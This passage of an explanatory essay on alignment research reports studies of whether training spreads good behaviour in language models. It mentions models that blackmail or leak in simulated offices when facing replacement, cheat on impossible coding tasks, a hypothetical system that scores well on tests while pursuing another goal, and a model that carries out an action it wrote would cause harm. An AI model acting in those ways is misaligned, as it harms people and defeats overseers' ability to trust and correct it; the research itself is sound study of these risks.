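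The advantage may shrink with more training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on enough conversations with written reasoning, the method without the documents caught up, and harmful behaviour fell almost to zero either way. Li and colleagues say they need harder tests to find out whether the documents still help at that scale. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems, and a low rate of blackmail or leaking in one family of simulated offices is limited evidence of what a model would do elsewhere.

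### Does good behaviour spread?

Bensinger argued that a system with some of the right values is under no pressure to acquire the others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Earlier studies had found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The OpenAI researchers asked whether good behaviour spreads too.

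The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas of life. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. They trained one model with reinforcement learning on 5% these conversations and 95% ordinary training data, and a second model for the same amount on ordinary data alone.

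The first model did better than the ordinary model on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not built from these conversations, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In one example, a student had lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes and wanted an honest way to save the grade. The ordinary model suggested including typical values labelled as illustrative. The first model told the student not to invent numbers and to hand in an incomplete report that explained the loss.

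The most informative version used only conversations about health for the extra training. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can seem to succeed only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. That is a large improvement for training on health conversations, though the model probably still cheated a good deal.

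The researchers also trained a model on the same mixed conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The broader improvement therefore came from the reward rather than from reading about difficult situations. This supports 1a3orn's claim that developers can penalize wrong conduct, and counts against the strongest version of Bensinger's claim that training a model in some values doesn't give it the others.

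Good behaviours seem to be only loosely linked, though. When the researchers compared several generations of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two alignment tests was only about 0.11, so a model that does well on one test is only slightly more likely to do well on another. Bad behaviour also spreads, so developers who accidentally reward a little dishonesty could make a model behave badly in other ways.

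The model with extra training also kept more of its good behaviour when told to behave badly. When the researchers told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the other model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both improved by similar amounts when told to act as a careful adviser, so the extra training had not just made the model ignore instructions.

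In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and checked whether they got worse in other ways. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model trained for good behaviour fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because a long period of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

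Neither training study rules out the system that makes diamonds because it wants to calculate pi. Such a system would do well on all 53 tests if it thought that good scores served its purpose. But the studies make it less plausible that training can teach only the particular behaviour it rewards. Good conduct in conversations about medicine carried over to code, and short question-and-answer exchanges changed what a model did when it thought it was about to be replaced.

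### What developers gain from a model that knows values

When a model knows human values, a developer can write "be considerate to guests" in a specification and rely on the model to know roughly what that covers, including cases the developer never thought of. The man in Yudkowsky's story could not rely on his wishing device in this way. The same knowledge lets another model check whether a response was considerate, which would be far too expensive to have people do millions of times.

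They may also gain a starting point for training. Strengthening a concept that a model already has is probably easier than building one from nothing, and the cheese experiment depended on concepts the model already had. The small share of special data in OpenAI's experiment also fits this explanation, although OpenAI did not compare its model with one that knew less about human values.

A developer's description of values is only as useful as what the model has learned about them. The model's knowledge of everyday American manners may be very good, but a developer who wrote "respect local customs" would be relying on knowledge that the 90-society survey found to be weak. A developer who wanted a model to follow people's idealised values would be referring to something nobody has yet described.

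These gains also don't depend on values being easier to learn than physics. A specification works if the model understands the words in it, even if the model learned physics first. A model that learns values more easily than physics might still, like Mythos 5, write that an action would harm someone and then carry it out.
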